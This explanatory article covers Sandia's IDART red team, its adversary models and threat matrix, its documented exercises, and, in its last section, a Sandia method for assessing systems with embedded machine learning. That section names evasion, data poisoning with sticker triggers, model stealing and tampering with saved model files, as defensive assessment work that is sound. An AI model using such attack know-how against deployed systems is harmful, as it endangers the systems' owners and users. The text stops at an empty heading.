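# Sandia's Information Design Assurance Red Team (IDART) and the red teaming of AI systems

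## What is IDART, what has it tested and what does it teach?

The Information Design Assurance Red Team (IDART) is a group of security assessors at Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory that works mainly on nuclear weapons. IDART is also the name of the group's method. Since 1996, its members have played the attacker against computer networks, control systems and other information systems, at the owners' invitation, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. AI developers now use "red teaming" to mean adversarial testing of their models, but Sandia's usage is older and more exact. There is no public record of IDART assessing a modern machine-learning system.

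### Secure from whom?

Sandia defines red teaming as authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), the slides of a Sandia course, explains that "adversary-based" means the assessors must account for the motivation, goals, knowledge, skills, tools and means of one or more adversaries. Someone who only scans a network and lists the results has assessed it but not red teamed it, because they haven't considered an adversary.

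The insistence on an adversary follows from how Robbins and colleagues define security. A secure system works as intended, and only as intended, even when an adversary tries to make it do otherwise. By that definition, a system is secure only against particular adversaries. A payroll database may withstand an amateur hacker but not a foreign intelligence service or a disgruntled clerk who has a password. Managers therefore need to ask "Secure from whom?", and then what knowledge, skills and tools that attacker has. IDART answers these questions with adversary models, which are profiles of types of attacker.

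Sellers of security testing use the same words for different products. *Assessment Choices*, a Sandia National Laboratories leaflet for prospective customers, distinguishes four types of assessment by what the customer wants to find out. A penetration test is for an owner who wants to know whether and how someone can get in. A vulnerability assessment is for an owner of commodity equipment who wants a neutral party to find its weaknesses. A security audit is for an owner who wants to know whether systems and policies meet a standard. A red team assessment is for an owner whose custom or critical system faces capable or adaptive adversaries.

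The distinction is sound, even though it is also marketing and Sandia had something to offer in the last category. An audit checks a system against a set of rules, and an adaptive attacker may well know those rules too.

### From one team to one method among three

Michael Skroch started IDART in 1996. By 2000, when Sandia National Laboratories issued the press release *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses*, Ruth Duggan was leading the team and Skroch had moved to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency and one of the team's principal sponsors. Groups typically had three to eight members, and jobs took from a week to five months. Sandia did not name its clients, but said they included two very large corporations and several key government agencies.

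AFCEA's *Information Systems See Red*, an undated profile from Duggan's years in charge, describes a core team of about 20 people who could call on more than 120 specialists elsewhere in the laboratory. Duggan reasoned that a real adversary would also hire people with the skills it lacked. An analysis usually took eight to 12 weeks. The team did not bid against private firms for work. It liked to have one to three of the customer's people take part, since they would have to act on the results.

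IDART was by then part of a larger Sandia program, Information Operations Red Team and Assessments (IORTA), which Skroch was managing when eWeek (2006) interviewed him. He said the Environmental Protection Agency had wanted an assessment of the computer security of every water plant in the country that served more than 100,000 people, about 350 plants. Skroch's teams could not visit them all, so they assessed five in detail, including the Washington Aqueduct, and reduced their method to an audit tool that plant owners could use themselves after basic training. Detailed red team work does not scale to hundreds of sites, so Sandia turned it into something close to the compliance-style product that its own leaflet distinguishes from red teaming.

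A Sandia group called CASA now uses IDART as one of its three methods, as it explains in Sandia National Laboratories' *Cooperative Adversarial Security Assessments*. The group applies IDART mainly to systems still in design and development. It uses DEMONS (Dynamic Engagement Methods for Operative Networks and Systems) for networks already in production, and FDAM (Field Device Assessment Methodology) for remote sensors and controllers in industrial plants. It can also combine the three methods.

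CASA describes its history as a move from a "pure" red team approach towards cooperation with the system's owner. The cooperation is meant to widen the search. At a coal-fired power plant, for example, assessors might look at the smokestack scrubbers. The plant can generate electricity without them, but an attacker who disabled them could force a shutdown on environmental grounds. The move looks more like a shift of emphasis than a major change, since Duggan was already putting customers on her teams.

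### Thirty-five out of thirty-five

Sandia National Laboratories announced in the 2000 press release that IDART had taken on 35 information systems over the previous two years and had either broken into each one or devised a successful mock attack on it. The team's spokespeople concluded from this that competent outsiders can hack into almost any networked computer, however well guarded.

The figure supports a weaker conclusion than that. Sandia did not say how many of the 35 systems the team had actually entered and how many it had only devised an attack against. AFCEA reported that demonstrating an attack was an optional last step in IDART's procedure at the time, and that the team could do it on a mock-up in Sandia's own laboratory. The 35 systems were also not a representative sample, because their owners had invited the team in, and some of those owners presumably had reason to worry.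 Finally, a 100% success rate does not distinguish fairly good systems from dreadful ones.

However, the team accepted handicaps that few criminals would. It used only publicly available attacks, and it sometimes told the defenders in advance exactly how and when it would attack, which gave them time to prepare. Duggan conceded that fortified positions took longer to break into, "but on the order of minutes, not hours". Her colleagues also said that the point was to keep good data, not to keep score.

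The press release mentions one challenge to the record, from inside Sandia. Steve Goldsmith's group there had built a defence out of "intelligent agents", which were programs written in LISP and unrelated to today's language-model agents. Each computer in a network ran one agent. The agents shared reports of odd requests with each other, and they closed ports and cut off any computer that seemed to be compromised. According to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia-developed intelligent software agents challenge electronic intruders* (2000), a group of these agents protected five linked computers in March 2000 through two full working days of attack by four members of the Red Team. Ray Parks, who led the attackers, praised the software for recognizing attacks that ordinary virus checkers would miss.

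In September Goldsmith invited the Red Team back for a week. Gibbs (2000) watched the rematch and reported on it for *Scientific American* in *Red Team versus the Agents*. The agents had to protect a system that sends lists of approved visitors to the guards at highly sensitive facilities. The attackers had set themselves six goals, called "flags", each a disaster for the system's owner. They captured an important one by the second day. A programmer on the agent project, playing a corrupt insider, planted a bug that sent an approved name and an impostor's name one after the other, under the same ID number. When the approved name went first, a machine crashed and alarms went off, but when the impostor's name went first, the guard's screen showed the impostor and the agents detected nothing. Over the next three days the Red Team captured all but one of the remaining flags.

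Then Stephen Kaufman, the team's LISP expert, found from reading the source code that the agents would execute almost any correctly formatted command. One of the agents' own developers helped the Red Team attack his system. By the end they had a virus, made specifically for the agents, that stole the cryptographic keys of the officials who approve the names. Goldsmith called this attack the most devastating and noted that it would have worked without an insider. He also said that adding a single line of code would stop it.

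The one exception to the record lasted about six months. The attackers in September had a week, an insider and a specialist reading the code, while the March result probably largely reflected how far four people could get in two days. Anyone who reads that a system "withstood red teaming" should ask who the attackers were, how long they had and what access they were given.

### The experiments for DARPA

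Private clients get a confidential report, but DARPA's research programs published more. They used red teams instead to find out whether a new kind of defence worked. The earliest public account is *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), which Wood and Duggan presented at a DARPA conference in January 2000. They had applied their analysis process to five projects in DARPA's Information Technology Office, and argued that red teaming is most useful while a system is still in development and its designers can easily change it.

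A second project, for DARPA, tested the hypothesis that a defence that changes during an attack gives better assurance than one that only blocks and detects. Dorene Kewley of the research contractor BBN Technologies and Julie Bouchard of IDART report in *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (2001) that in most cases each attack ran twice, first against prevention and detection alone and then with automatic response added. The results supported the hypothesis. Repeating the same attack is a good way to isolate what the response adds, but it doesn't show what an adaptive adversary would do after learning how the response behaves.

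The best documented exercise ran from October 2002 to May 2003. In *Testing a Collaborative DDoS Defense in a Red Team/Blue Team Exercise*, Mirkovic, Reiher and colleagues (2008) describe how four Sandia researchers attacked two defences against distributed denial of service (DDoS). In a DDoS attack, many hijacked machines flood a victim with traffic until legitimate users cannot get through. The paper identifies the attackers as experienced red teamers from Sandia but does not name IDART.

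One of the defences, COSSACK, put a watchdog on each network and let the watchdogs warn one another. The other, D-WARD, sat where a network meets the rest of the internet and slowed outgoing traffic that looked like an attack. It judged most kinds of traffic by the ratio of packets sent to packets received, because a flood, unlike an ordinary exchange, runs mostly in one direction. When the two worked together, both could raise an alarm, but only D-WARD could act on it.

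The Sandia team had full knowledge of both systems, and the developers had to freeze their code. The rules also protected the defences considerably, because the attackers could not try to crash them, touch the routers, or use floods made up entirely of legitimate requests. The attackers wrote their attacks as scripts, tried them on their own small network, and handed them to BBN, the neutral party, to run on a test network. The measure of success was the legitimate traffic that still reached the victim, as a share of the normal level.

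| Attack | How it works | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple flood (UDP packets) | Four machines send as fast as they can | 5% | 87% |
| Rolling flood (two attackers at a time, large packets) | Machines take turns, so that each one stops before the defence has fully reacted | 25% | 86% |
| Rolling flood plus connection flood (after the first five minutes) | Half-open connections also fill the victim's connection table | 36% | 52% |
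| Forged acknowledgements (slowest version) | Helper machines fake the victim's replies | 54% | 54% |

The rolling flood is instructive because it failed. The attackers had found that D-WARD took about five seconds to suppress a flood and that COSSACK stopped treating a machine as suspect after about 60, so each machine flooded for five or six seconds and then paused for a minute. They expected this to succeed most of the time. On the test network, whose hardware differed from their own, the timing was off and the defences handled the attack.

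The forged acknowledgements worked as planned. For every connection request that an attacking machine sent, a helper on an undefended network sent back a reply that seemed to come from the victim. D-WARD therefore classed the traffic as a healthy two-way exchange and let it all through. COSSACK raised the alarm, but to no effect. Faster versions of the attack cut legitimate traffic by 90% and 95%, and the defences made essentially no difference. This is the strongest published example of what a Sandia red team can add. The attackers studied how the defence identifies normal traffic and then made their attack look normal. Mirkovic and colleagues admit that designers, their own profession, lean towards tests that show their system working.

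The teams ran each experiment five times but kept the data from only one run, so nobody can calculate error bars for the percentages. The scripts probably also made the attackers look weaker than they were, since all the teams agreed that live control would have made the attacks more effective. The developers improved their design over the following months, but there was no time or money to repeat the exercise against the improved version.

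### The courses

Sandia has put a good part of its effort into teaching. Its main course, Red Teaming for Program Managers (RT4PM), is for the people who commission red teams, not for attackers. Experience had convinced Robbins and colleagues that many of the biggest obstacles to a successful assessment concern why someone wants it, what the team must deliver, who does the work and what happens to the results, all of which the customer decides. The course therefore teaches customers four steps: determine the need, specify what the team should do, identify the right team, and plan to use what it delivers.

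At the first step the answer may be no. Robbins and colleagues list the conditions under which red teaming may be a poor choice:

- the environment in which the system will operate is unknown;
- the owner already knows what the security problems are;
- an attack would do negligible harm;
- a static model, a test bench or a tool could do the job;
- compliance testing or certification is enough;
- the owner is "not prepared for an extreme answer".

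The last item is a fair warning, because a red team is of little use to a manager who could not cancel or redesign the program no matter what the team found.

For the second step, Sandia divides red teaming into eight types and says that most real assessments will mix them. The descriptions below condense those in Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017).

| Type | What the team does | What the customer should know |
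|---|---|---|
| Design assurance | Helps ensure that a system will achieve its mission in a hostile environment | Needs no working system; often pays best on prototypes or early documents |
| Hypothesis testing | Runs experiments to confirm or reject a conjecture about security | Overly tight rules of engagement can spoil it |
| Benchmarking | Sets a baseline against which to compare later or rival versions | Needs a written and consistent method |
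| Behavioral | Records how one specific adversary might act in a given context | Often needs people who come from the adversary's demographic |
| Gaming | Plays out attack scenarios in a simulated environment | Suits mainly problems of human decision making |
| Operational | Acts as a live opponent in a realistic deployment | The team usually has less time to prepare than a real adversary |
| Penetration testing | Finds out whether and how it can defeat the controls on access | Usually needs a working system; covers one point in time |
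| Analytical | Uses formal and mathematical methods to evaluate an adversary's courses of action | Usually involves no field work |

The customer leaflet presents a penetration test as an alternative to a red team assessment, while the course treats it as a type of red teaming. The course materials describe the testers as "possibly modeling a particular adversary", so a penetration test may not include an adversary model. It meets Sandia's definition of red teaming only when it does.

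The third step includes a long list of questions to ask a prospective team, such as how it reproduces the behaviour of a particular adversary, whether another team could reproduce its results, and whether it has a conflict of interest with the customer's program and how it knows. For the fourth, Sandia advises reusing the output. For instance, developers can use an attack plan to replay the attack against a proposed fix and against later versions of the system.

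By 2007 the course had reached hundreds of program managers, analysts and commanders, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Greater infrastructure security against global threats taught at Sandia-hosted conference* (2007). A one-day companion course on measurement followed a year later. In *Red Team Metrics*, Clem, Mateski and colleagues (2008) describe how to start from the customer's business questions, choose measures that bear on them, collect the data during the assessment, analyze the risk and report it. They repeat the security writer Andrew Jaquith's advice that a good metric is a number with a unit, such as hours or dollars, and that ratings of high, medium and low are poor metrics.

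The part of the course on gathering data, Sandia National Laboratories' *Collect Data to Address Target Metrics* (2008), covers measures of attacks, vulnerabilities, consequences, adversaries, protections and overall threat. It warns that a count of vulnerabilities includes only the known ones, and that there are always others. Sandia suggests starting instead from a consequence that the owner fears and trying to show that every path to it is blocked. That would be a much stronger result than a low count, though it depends on how complete the list of paths is. Sandia seems to have become less ambitious about measurement since then, as it now recommends a CASA assessment to owners who want a qualitative measure of their security.

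Training for the attackers themselves has been harder to get. In 2008 Sandia offered it only "occasionally" and case by case to qualified groups, according to its fact sheet *Information Design Assurance Red Team*. Later William Atkins and Benjamin Anderson of Sandia gave a three-day demonstration to Team Orlando, a partnership of military training and simulation organisations in Florida, from January 31 to February 2 (Sandia's account gives no year). Half a day went to RT4PM and the rest to the IDART Methodology course, in which students work through a practice assessment. Team Orlando was meant to take over most of the general training for the armed services, which would free Sandia's staff to assess large systems. The Marine Corps soon adopted the template and began to adapt it. Sandia now offers RT4PM in classroom sessions at its own site, by arrangement with CASA, and has announced an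 online version.

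## How does an IDART assessment model attackers and find attacks?

The procedure behind the courses has five activities, which Sandia National Laboratories lists on IDART's current web page. The assessors characterize the system, identify its nightmare consequences, analyze its strengths and weaknesses, look for vulnerabilities that could lead to those consequences, and report ranked ways to fix them. Waymire (2024) presented the same five activities in a Purdue University seminar, *IDART (Information Design Assurance Red Team)*. McCrory, Parks and Hutchinson (2015) describe the method more fully in *An Adversary’s View of Your Digital System*, which they wrote to persuade the designers of nuclear power plants to use it.

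### The five activities

To characterize a system, the team collects documents, visits sites, interviews staff and checks whether the system as built matches its design. It then draws several "views" of the system, such as its physical layout, its logical functions and its behaviour over time. A weakness may show up in only one view. Ruth Duggan told AFCEA about customers who had protected their data center with access controls and tokens but left the wiring closet in a common area. A network diagram would not show where the closet was. The team uses the views to identify single points of failure and the parts an attacker would value most, and the system's owner checks that the views are accurate.

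Nightmare consequences are the outcomes the owner most fears, and the team asks executives for them directly. At an energy company, the obvious one is losing the ability to produce or distribute energy. Sandia's 2008 fact sheet put identifying these consequences first, while McCrory and colleagues have the customer state them during planning, so the order is evidently flexible. According to the course slides in Sandia National Laboratories' *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008), the team sometimes discovers a consequence worse than any the customer had thought of. In another part of the same course, Sandia warns students that the customer's fears may not match any attacker's goals, and expects the team to tell the customer when a real adversary would probably leave a valued asset alone.

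In practice, the team does the third and fourth activities together. It works out how the system would perform under attack, including what it does well, and brainstorms attacks with specialists in the relevant technology. It checks each step of an attack against the design and records the results in an attack graph, a diagram with the attacker's possible entry points on one side, the goals on the other and the steps in between. The team saves the complete graph before filtering it, first by what the chosen adversary could do and then by the rules of engagement, which limit what the team itself may try. If the owner later starts to worry about a stronger adversary, the team can filter the complete graph again.

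The report then ranks the mitigations. McCrory and colleagues call an assessment useless unless the customer can act on the findings.

Throughout the assessment, the owner hands over documents and the staff answer questions. Sandia works this way so that the assessors can find as many attack paths as possible in the time they have. The team also assumed, according to Sandia's 2000 press release, that a cyberterrorist can learn how a system is designed. The documents therefore take the place of months of reconnaissance, but this means the team can't tell the owner how long an outsider would have needed to learn the same things.

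IDART prefers to start at the design stage, when changes are cheap. McCrory and colleagues add that designers can then use the attack graph to decide where to put a security sensor or an extra access check. But there is usually no physical system to test at that stage, so the attacks remain untested and may not work. The rolling flood in the DDoS exercise, for example, failed on hardware that the attackers had not tried. McCrory and colleagues also describe these assessments as snapshots in time, which the team must partly redo whenever the threat or the design changes.

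### Adversary models

An adversary model records an attacker's measurable capabilities (knowledge, access and resources) and intangibles such as motivation and tolerance of risk. The team uses the model mainly to screen attacks, comparing what each attack in the graph requires with what the adversary has and removing those the adversary could not mount. For example, Ruth Duggan told AFCEA that an individual hacker is unlikely to be behind a break-in that would cost $100,000.

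Intangibles such as aversion to risk also rule out attacks. In 2000, IDART preferred to model a cyberterrorist, whom the team assumed to be averse to risk and anxious not to be caught. Team member David Duggan said such people look for places that defenders forget: "Why attack a firewall when a modem is wide open?" He thought a typical hacker might not mind being caught afterwards and might even want the notoriety. A noisy attack would therefore remain plausible for the hacker but not for the cyberterrorist, even if the cyberterrorist had more skill.

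Screening keeps the work manageable, but a mistake in the attacker model can cause assessors to miss a real attack. McCrory and colleagues warn in particular against "mirroring", where assessors assume that the attacker shares their values and would never do something with grave consequences.

A good team can also fail to represent its chosen adversary, as *Red Team Methodology*, a page on IDART's former website, explained. No team has the knowledge and experience to do everything that every attacker might do, so a team that can play adversaries A and B may be unable to play C. The owner then has to find another team or combine two. Even a team that could play C may not use C's full range of behaviour in a given assessment, and nobody would notice without a written model and some measurements. Experience can also make a team less accurate, because it carries what it learned on one job into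 the next, which improves the team but doesn't necessarily make it more like the adversary.

### From names to levels

IDART's first attacker models were named types, including outsiders such as hackers, hacker coalitions, organized crime, cyberterrorists and foreign intelligence services, and insiders such as application designers and network administrators. Bradley Wood, who led the team for two years, was mainly responsible for the cyberterrorist model. According to *Modeling Behavior of the Cyber Terrorist* (2010), a blog summary of an article by Wood and Gregg Schudel, the two conceded that this adversary might be purely theoretical. They placed its sophistication somewhere between that of a sophisticated hacker and that of a foreign intelligence organization.

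By 2008 Sandia was teaching that the original models had "lacked adequate structure and definition" (Sandia National Laboratories, *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics*, slides, 2008). *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a report for the Department of Homeland Security by Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), gives another objection, that labels such as "hacktivist" or "nation state" carry preconceptions about motives and resources that get in the way of asking what the attacker can actually do.

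The replacement was the Generic Threat Matrix, which *Categorizing Threat* (David Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) sets out in full. It has eight levels, from 1 for the most capable attacker to 8 for the least, and it leaves out motives and goals. The practical reason for dropping the names was that most detailed information about highly capable groups is classified, and the people who run power grids can't see it. With the matrix, an intelligence agency could tell a utility to expect a Level 3 attacker without revealing who it was.

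Duggan and colleagues define seven attributes. The first three describe the attacker's commitment and the other four its resources.

- **Intensity** is how far the attacker will go and what it will risk. At the high level it accepts deaths, including those of its own members; at the medium level, prison; at the low level, neither.
- **Stealth** is its ability to keep its goal, structure and operations secret.
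- **Time** is how long it can spend on planning, developing and deploying an attack.
- **Technical personnel** is the number of people who can build and deploy the means of attack, which may be far fewer than the membership. "Tens of tens" means several small groups with limited communication between them.
- **Cyber knowledge** is theoretical and practical skill with computers, networks and automated systems. A high rating also requires a training program and a research program.
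- **Kinetic knowledge** is the same for physical systems.
- **Access** is the ability to get a member inside a restricted system, for instance by planting an insider, blackmailing an employee or breaking into a network.

In the matrix below, H, M and L stand for high, medium and low. The four resources come first, then the three attributes of commitment.

| Level | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access | Intensity | Stealth | Time |
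|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds | H | H | H | H | H | Years to decades |
| 2 | Tens of tens | M | H | M | H | H | Years to decades |
| 3 | Tens of tens | H | M | M | H | H | Months to years |
| 4 | Tens | H | M | M | M | H | Weeks to months |
| 5 | Tens | M | M | M | H | M | Weeks to months |
| 6 | Ones | M | M | L | M | M | Weeks to months |
| 7 | Tens | L | L | L | M | M | Months to years |
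| 8 | Ones | L | L | L | L | L | Days to weeks |

Duggan and colleagues deliberately leave money out of the attributes that set an attacker's level, because currencies fluctuate and a sum of money is hard to translate into capability. They treat it as a "multiplier" that can improve other attributes without changing the level. They also exclude from the knowledge ratings any skill that the attacker buys from outside, which is hard to reconcile with IDART's practice of bringing in specialists on the grounds that a real adversary would hire them.

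### Are the levels a ranking?

Suppose an attack on a power plant requires writing new malicious software for its controllers and getting it inside through a contractor with limited access. The attacker needs high cyber knowledge and at least medium access. Levels 1, 3 and 4 in the matrix qualify. Level 2 does not, because its cyber knowledge is only medium, although it has decades to prepare and more people than Level 4. An owner who blocked everything a Level 2 attacker could do, and assumed this also covered the levels below it in the matrix, would still be open to this attack from Level 4.

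Level 1 equals or exceeds Level 2 on every attribute, and the same is true of 3 over 4, 5 over 6 and 7 over 8. But between 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7, each level is stronger than the other on at least one attribute. For example, Levels 1, 2, 3 and 7 could carry out a slow attack that needs little skill but many months and a team of ten, while Levels 4, 5 and 6 could not. Duggan and colleagues say only that each level is "in general" more dangerous than the one below it, and the qualification is necessary. Anyone who uses the matrix to screen attacks should compare the attack with the whole row and ignore the level number.

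### How well does the matrix hold up?

Duggan and colleagues say it is based on professional judgment informed by published literature, not on quantitative data. As validation, they report that a second Sandia team, which was studying attacks on cargo shipments, used the attributes in its attack trees, and that the attributes proved complete and independent of one another. They give no figures or procedure for that finding, so readers have to take it on trust.

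The second kind is a handful of case studies, including one on Estonia. In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of its capital, and attackers then flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic for at least two months. Working from news reports, Duggan and colleagues rate the attacker at Level 1, 2 or 3. They assume that a single organization was responsible, and acknowledge that if there were several groups, each would need its own analysis. But they also report that many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, partly because someone had posted instructions on Russian-language websites, so a crowd of Level 8 attackers might have done much of the same damage.

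Joseph Konopka, who called himself "Dr. Chaos" and sabotaged power and communications equipment in the United States, rates as Level 6. Vandals who shot at transmission towers or felled trees onto power lines rate as Level 7 or 8. These placements are reasonable, but the method could hardly have failed to place them, since it assigns an attacker who fits no level exactly to the most similar one. A fairly ordinary attacker can be equally similar to two neighbouring levels, although Duggan and colleagues say the levels are too far apart for this to happen. For example, a lone hacker with medium intensity and stealth, medium cyber knowledge, little physical knowledge, no inside access and a year available differs from Level 6 in two attributes and from Level 7 in two others, by one step in each.

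The claim that the attributes are independent has a more serious problem. Duggan and colleagues write that no attribute inherently depends on another, but a few pages later they write that attackers with more technical personnel "will necessarily have greater Intensity, Knowledge, and Access". These statements can't both be true, and the matrix contradicts the second, since Level 7 has tens of people and low knowledge while Level 6 has a few individuals and medium knowledge. Knowledge also depends on personnel by definition, rather than merely tending to occur with it. High knowledge includes running training and research programs, which Duggan and colleagues think a few individuals cannot do, so a lone expert can never score high on knowledge, however good he is.

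The levels also represent insiders poorly. Only Level 1 has high access, and both levels with a handful of people have low access, so no row describes a single administrator with unlimited access. This gap is serious, given that Ruth Duggan told AFCEA a malicious insider can do much more damage than an outsider.

The matrix, however, was meant to give government and industry a shared, unclassified vocabulary, and eight rough profiles may be good enough for telling a utility what kinds of attackers it faces. Mateski and colleagues make this case when they compare the matrix with Cyber Prep, a scheme from the research organization MITRE that rates capability, intent and targeting separately. Cyber Prep can describe an attacker with high capability and low intent, which the eight levels cannot. But an analyst using the eight levels only has to find the closest one, and Mateski and colleagues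 expect that to be adequate in most cases.

Sandia defined "stealth" inconsistently. In 2007 it meant the attacker's *ability* to stay secret. In the 2008 course slides it meant the attacker's *need* to stay secret, so "high" meant that the attacker could not tolerate discovery. The slides use the same matrix with the same letters, even though the new definition turns stealth from a strength into a handicap.

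IDART treats the matrix as a starting point, and McCrory and colleagues say they rarely use it without modification. For nuclear plants, they added columns for nuclear engineering knowledge and motivation, and matched the levels to a list of named attackers from the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance. A recreational hacker is Level 8 and a nation state is Level 1 or 2. A disgruntled employee is "6-", and a militant opponent of nuclear power is "3 to 7", a range so wide that it conveys almost nothing. The adapted matrix thus brought back named attackers and distinguished them mainly by their separate attributes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project on AI models that anyone can download, profiles attackers with ratings on six attributes, including money, and does not reduce them to a single level.

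### Measuring the result

The team uses an attack tree to check whether every path to a nightmare consequence is blocked. The tree puts the nightmare consequence at the top and breaks it down into the actions that would produce it. In an example from Mateski and colleagues, the attacker can succeed by action 1 alone, by action 2 alone, or by actions 3 and 4 together. The owner must therefore stop action 1, action 2, and either 3 or 4.

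The team can also rate each action for the skill, time or access it requires, and count how many attacks each level of the matrix can carry out. Mateski and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for ten attacks. Levels 1 and 2 can each carry out five of them, Level 3 four, Level 4 three, Levels 5 to 7 none, and Level 8 one. They say an apparent anomaly like Level 8's can occur, depending on the metrics. The 2007 attributes alone could not produce it, because Level 7 meets every minimum that Level 8 meets. It requires a metric on which a lower score lets an attacker do more, such as the need for secrecy, since an attacker who doesn't care about discovery can take noisy actions that others must avoid.

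Trees are good for trying out defences. For example, an analyst can raise the skill that one action requires from 3 to 5 and see which attacks are eliminated. Sandia also counts it as an advantage that trees don't need a probability of attack, which hardly anyone can estimate. But without that probability, an owner can't use the tree to calculate an expected loss or judge whether a defence is worth its price. The ratings are also mostly expert opinion. Mateski and colleagues admit that threat analysis still depended on each analyst's experience, and they proposed studying how novices would apply their system and then comparing them with experts.

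Adversary work factor, the effort an attacker needs to succeed, comes closest to being a number with a unit. Schudel and Wood hypothesized that it can be quantified and that it reveals the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex systems. Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* compares it to the ratings for safes, which specify how long a safe must withstand a burglar. Ruth Duggan gave an informal measurement of this kind when she remarked that fortified systems delayed her team by minutes, not hours.

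The metric works best for comparing two versions of a system against the same team with the same knowledge. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) sets a similar condition for a related measure, in which the attack that takes less effort is more powerful only if the efforts are comparable. A week of an expert's time is not obviously comparable to a month of an amateur's. The survey also describes a "weakest adversary" metric, which is the minimum capabilities an attack requires. On Sandia's matrix, the weakest level that could attack the power plant in the earlier example is Level 4, but reporting "Level 4 or better" would wrongly include Level 2.

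Measuring work factor also requires finding the easiest route. Sandia's course teaches students not to time the picking of the front door lock without recording that the back door has no lock. Publication also changes the work factor of a software attack. Every burglar has to drill a safe again, but once someone has published a software attack, the next attacker may need only minutes to run it. A work factor measured before publication is therefore a poor estimate of the effort needed afterwards.

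## How has Sandia applied red teaming to systems that contain machine learning?

An IDART team checks whether a system as built matches its design. Machine learning makes that harder, because a model learns its behaviour from data and nobody has written down the rules it follows. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest public account of how Sandia would assess such a system. In it, six Sandia researchers describe a "red-teaming inspired" method for professional testers, who mostly compare a system with its requirements.

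Smith (2023) had argued a few months earlier, in the slides for *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, that meeting the requirements isn't enough. A model can score well on its validation data and have the specified defences but still fail on real-world data or against an attack the specifications don't cover.

The paper covers only the security problems that the model adds. Smith and colleagues assume that someone also does a conventional cyber assessment of the whole system to find out, for example, how an intruder could gain higher privileges and keep access.

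### The eight steps

1. Define the goal and scope. The team and the owner settle how the model serves the system's purpose, the rules of engagement, and a threat model, which describes the attack or attacker to plan for.
2. Staff the team. It needs experts in machine learning and in attacks on it, who must also understand the system's field of use.
3. Gather information. The team reads the documents, interviews the developers and searches public sources for ways to subvert this type of model.
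4. Discover and scan. The team looks for places where someone could affect the model, mostly along the path that the data take. If the owner has not fully disclosed the model, the team has to find it first.
5. Assess vulnerabilities and performance. The team identifies weaknesses in the model and its surroundings and plans the attacks and tests.
6. Exploit. The team carries out the plans and records the effects on the model and on everything downstream of it.
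7. Analyze the impact. The team works out what each effect would mean for the system's purpose, proposes mitigations, and returns to any earlier step if it notices a gap.
8. Report. The report should let someone else reproduce the work, and should list what the team could not assess and the risk this leaves.

Smith's slides listed the model's developer and a stakeholder as possible team members. The published paper instead requires a team independent of the developers, so that nobody softens a finding to protect a career or a working relationship. This requirement was evidently added late, since the preprint by Smith and colleagues lacks it. It is also stricter than IDART's practice of putting customers on its teams.

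### Three lines of inquiry

Part of the assessment covers the infrastructure around the model. Sensors capture data, software prepares it for the model, and the results are stored, displayed or acted on directly. An attacker could interfere at each of these hand-offs. The team also checks the software libraries for known flaws. An intruder with access to this infrastructure may not need sophisticated mathematics, because it can be enough to replace the saved model file, change the threshold at which the system acts, or alter the data when the system queries or updates the model. This is probably the paper's most useful point, since academic evaluations typically examine a model in isolation.

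Another line draws on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and their data, and of defences against them. Smith and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attack:

- **Evasion.** The attacker crafts an input that the model misreads. Researchers have done this with noise that people can't see in an image, and with a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector.
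- **Poisoning.** The attacker tampers with the training data. For example, a poisoned model may read a stop sign as a different sign whenever a particular sticker is on it. Data from open sources are especially exposed.
- **Stealing.** The attacker queries the model many times in order to copy it or to infer what data its developers trained it on.
- **Misuse.** The attacker turns a working model to a malicious purpose, such as making fake videos for disinformation.

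The team chooses among these according to the threat model and the access it gives an attacker. Defences have had "limited success". Misuse fits the list poorly because the model works as built and the victim may have no connection to the system. The paper covers misuse in two sentences, which looks thin given that it was published ten months after ChatGPT came out.

The remaining line, performance, needs no attacker. The team inspects the training data, compares them with data from where the model is used, reviews the code and, if it can, retrains and retests the model itself. It reports results separately for important or under-represented groups in the data, because a good average could hide poor results for them. It also looks for "concept drift", where the world changes after training. For instance, a model that recognizes vehicles will eventually have to classify cars that did not exist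 when its developers collected the training pictures.

### What the assessors need

Smith and colleagues rate how necessary fourteen items are to each line of inquiry. "Low" means optional, and "medium" means nice to have. "High" means the team needs the item but can work around its absence, usually at extra cost. "Critical" means the team can't complete that line of inquiry satisfactorily without the item. The table below groups items that have identical ratings.

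| Item | Infrastructure | Performance | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation; the model's developer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Source code for the data | Medium | High | High |
| Training data; evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Source code for the model | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| System inputs | High | Medium | Medium |
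| Data processing | High | High | Medium |
| Data storage | High | High | High |
| Other system components; operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |
| Deployed machine-learning component | Critical | High | High |
| End users | Low | Medium | Medium |

Seven of the fourteen items are critical to at least one line of inquiry. Four of those seven come from the development stage: the training data, the evaluation data, the model's source code and the trained model. But assessors typically receive only the documentation and the deployed system, as the paper notes. By the paper's ratings, a typical assessment can therefore deal properly with the infrastructure but not with performance or attacks on the model. The paper allows the team to use substitutes for missing data but doesn't explain how good a substitute has to be.

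The ratings describe what a thorough assessor needs, but an attacker may need much less. For example, an attacker can copy a model by querying it, without seeing the training data. Withholding that data may therefore hinder assessors more than it hinders such an attacker.

### An invented example

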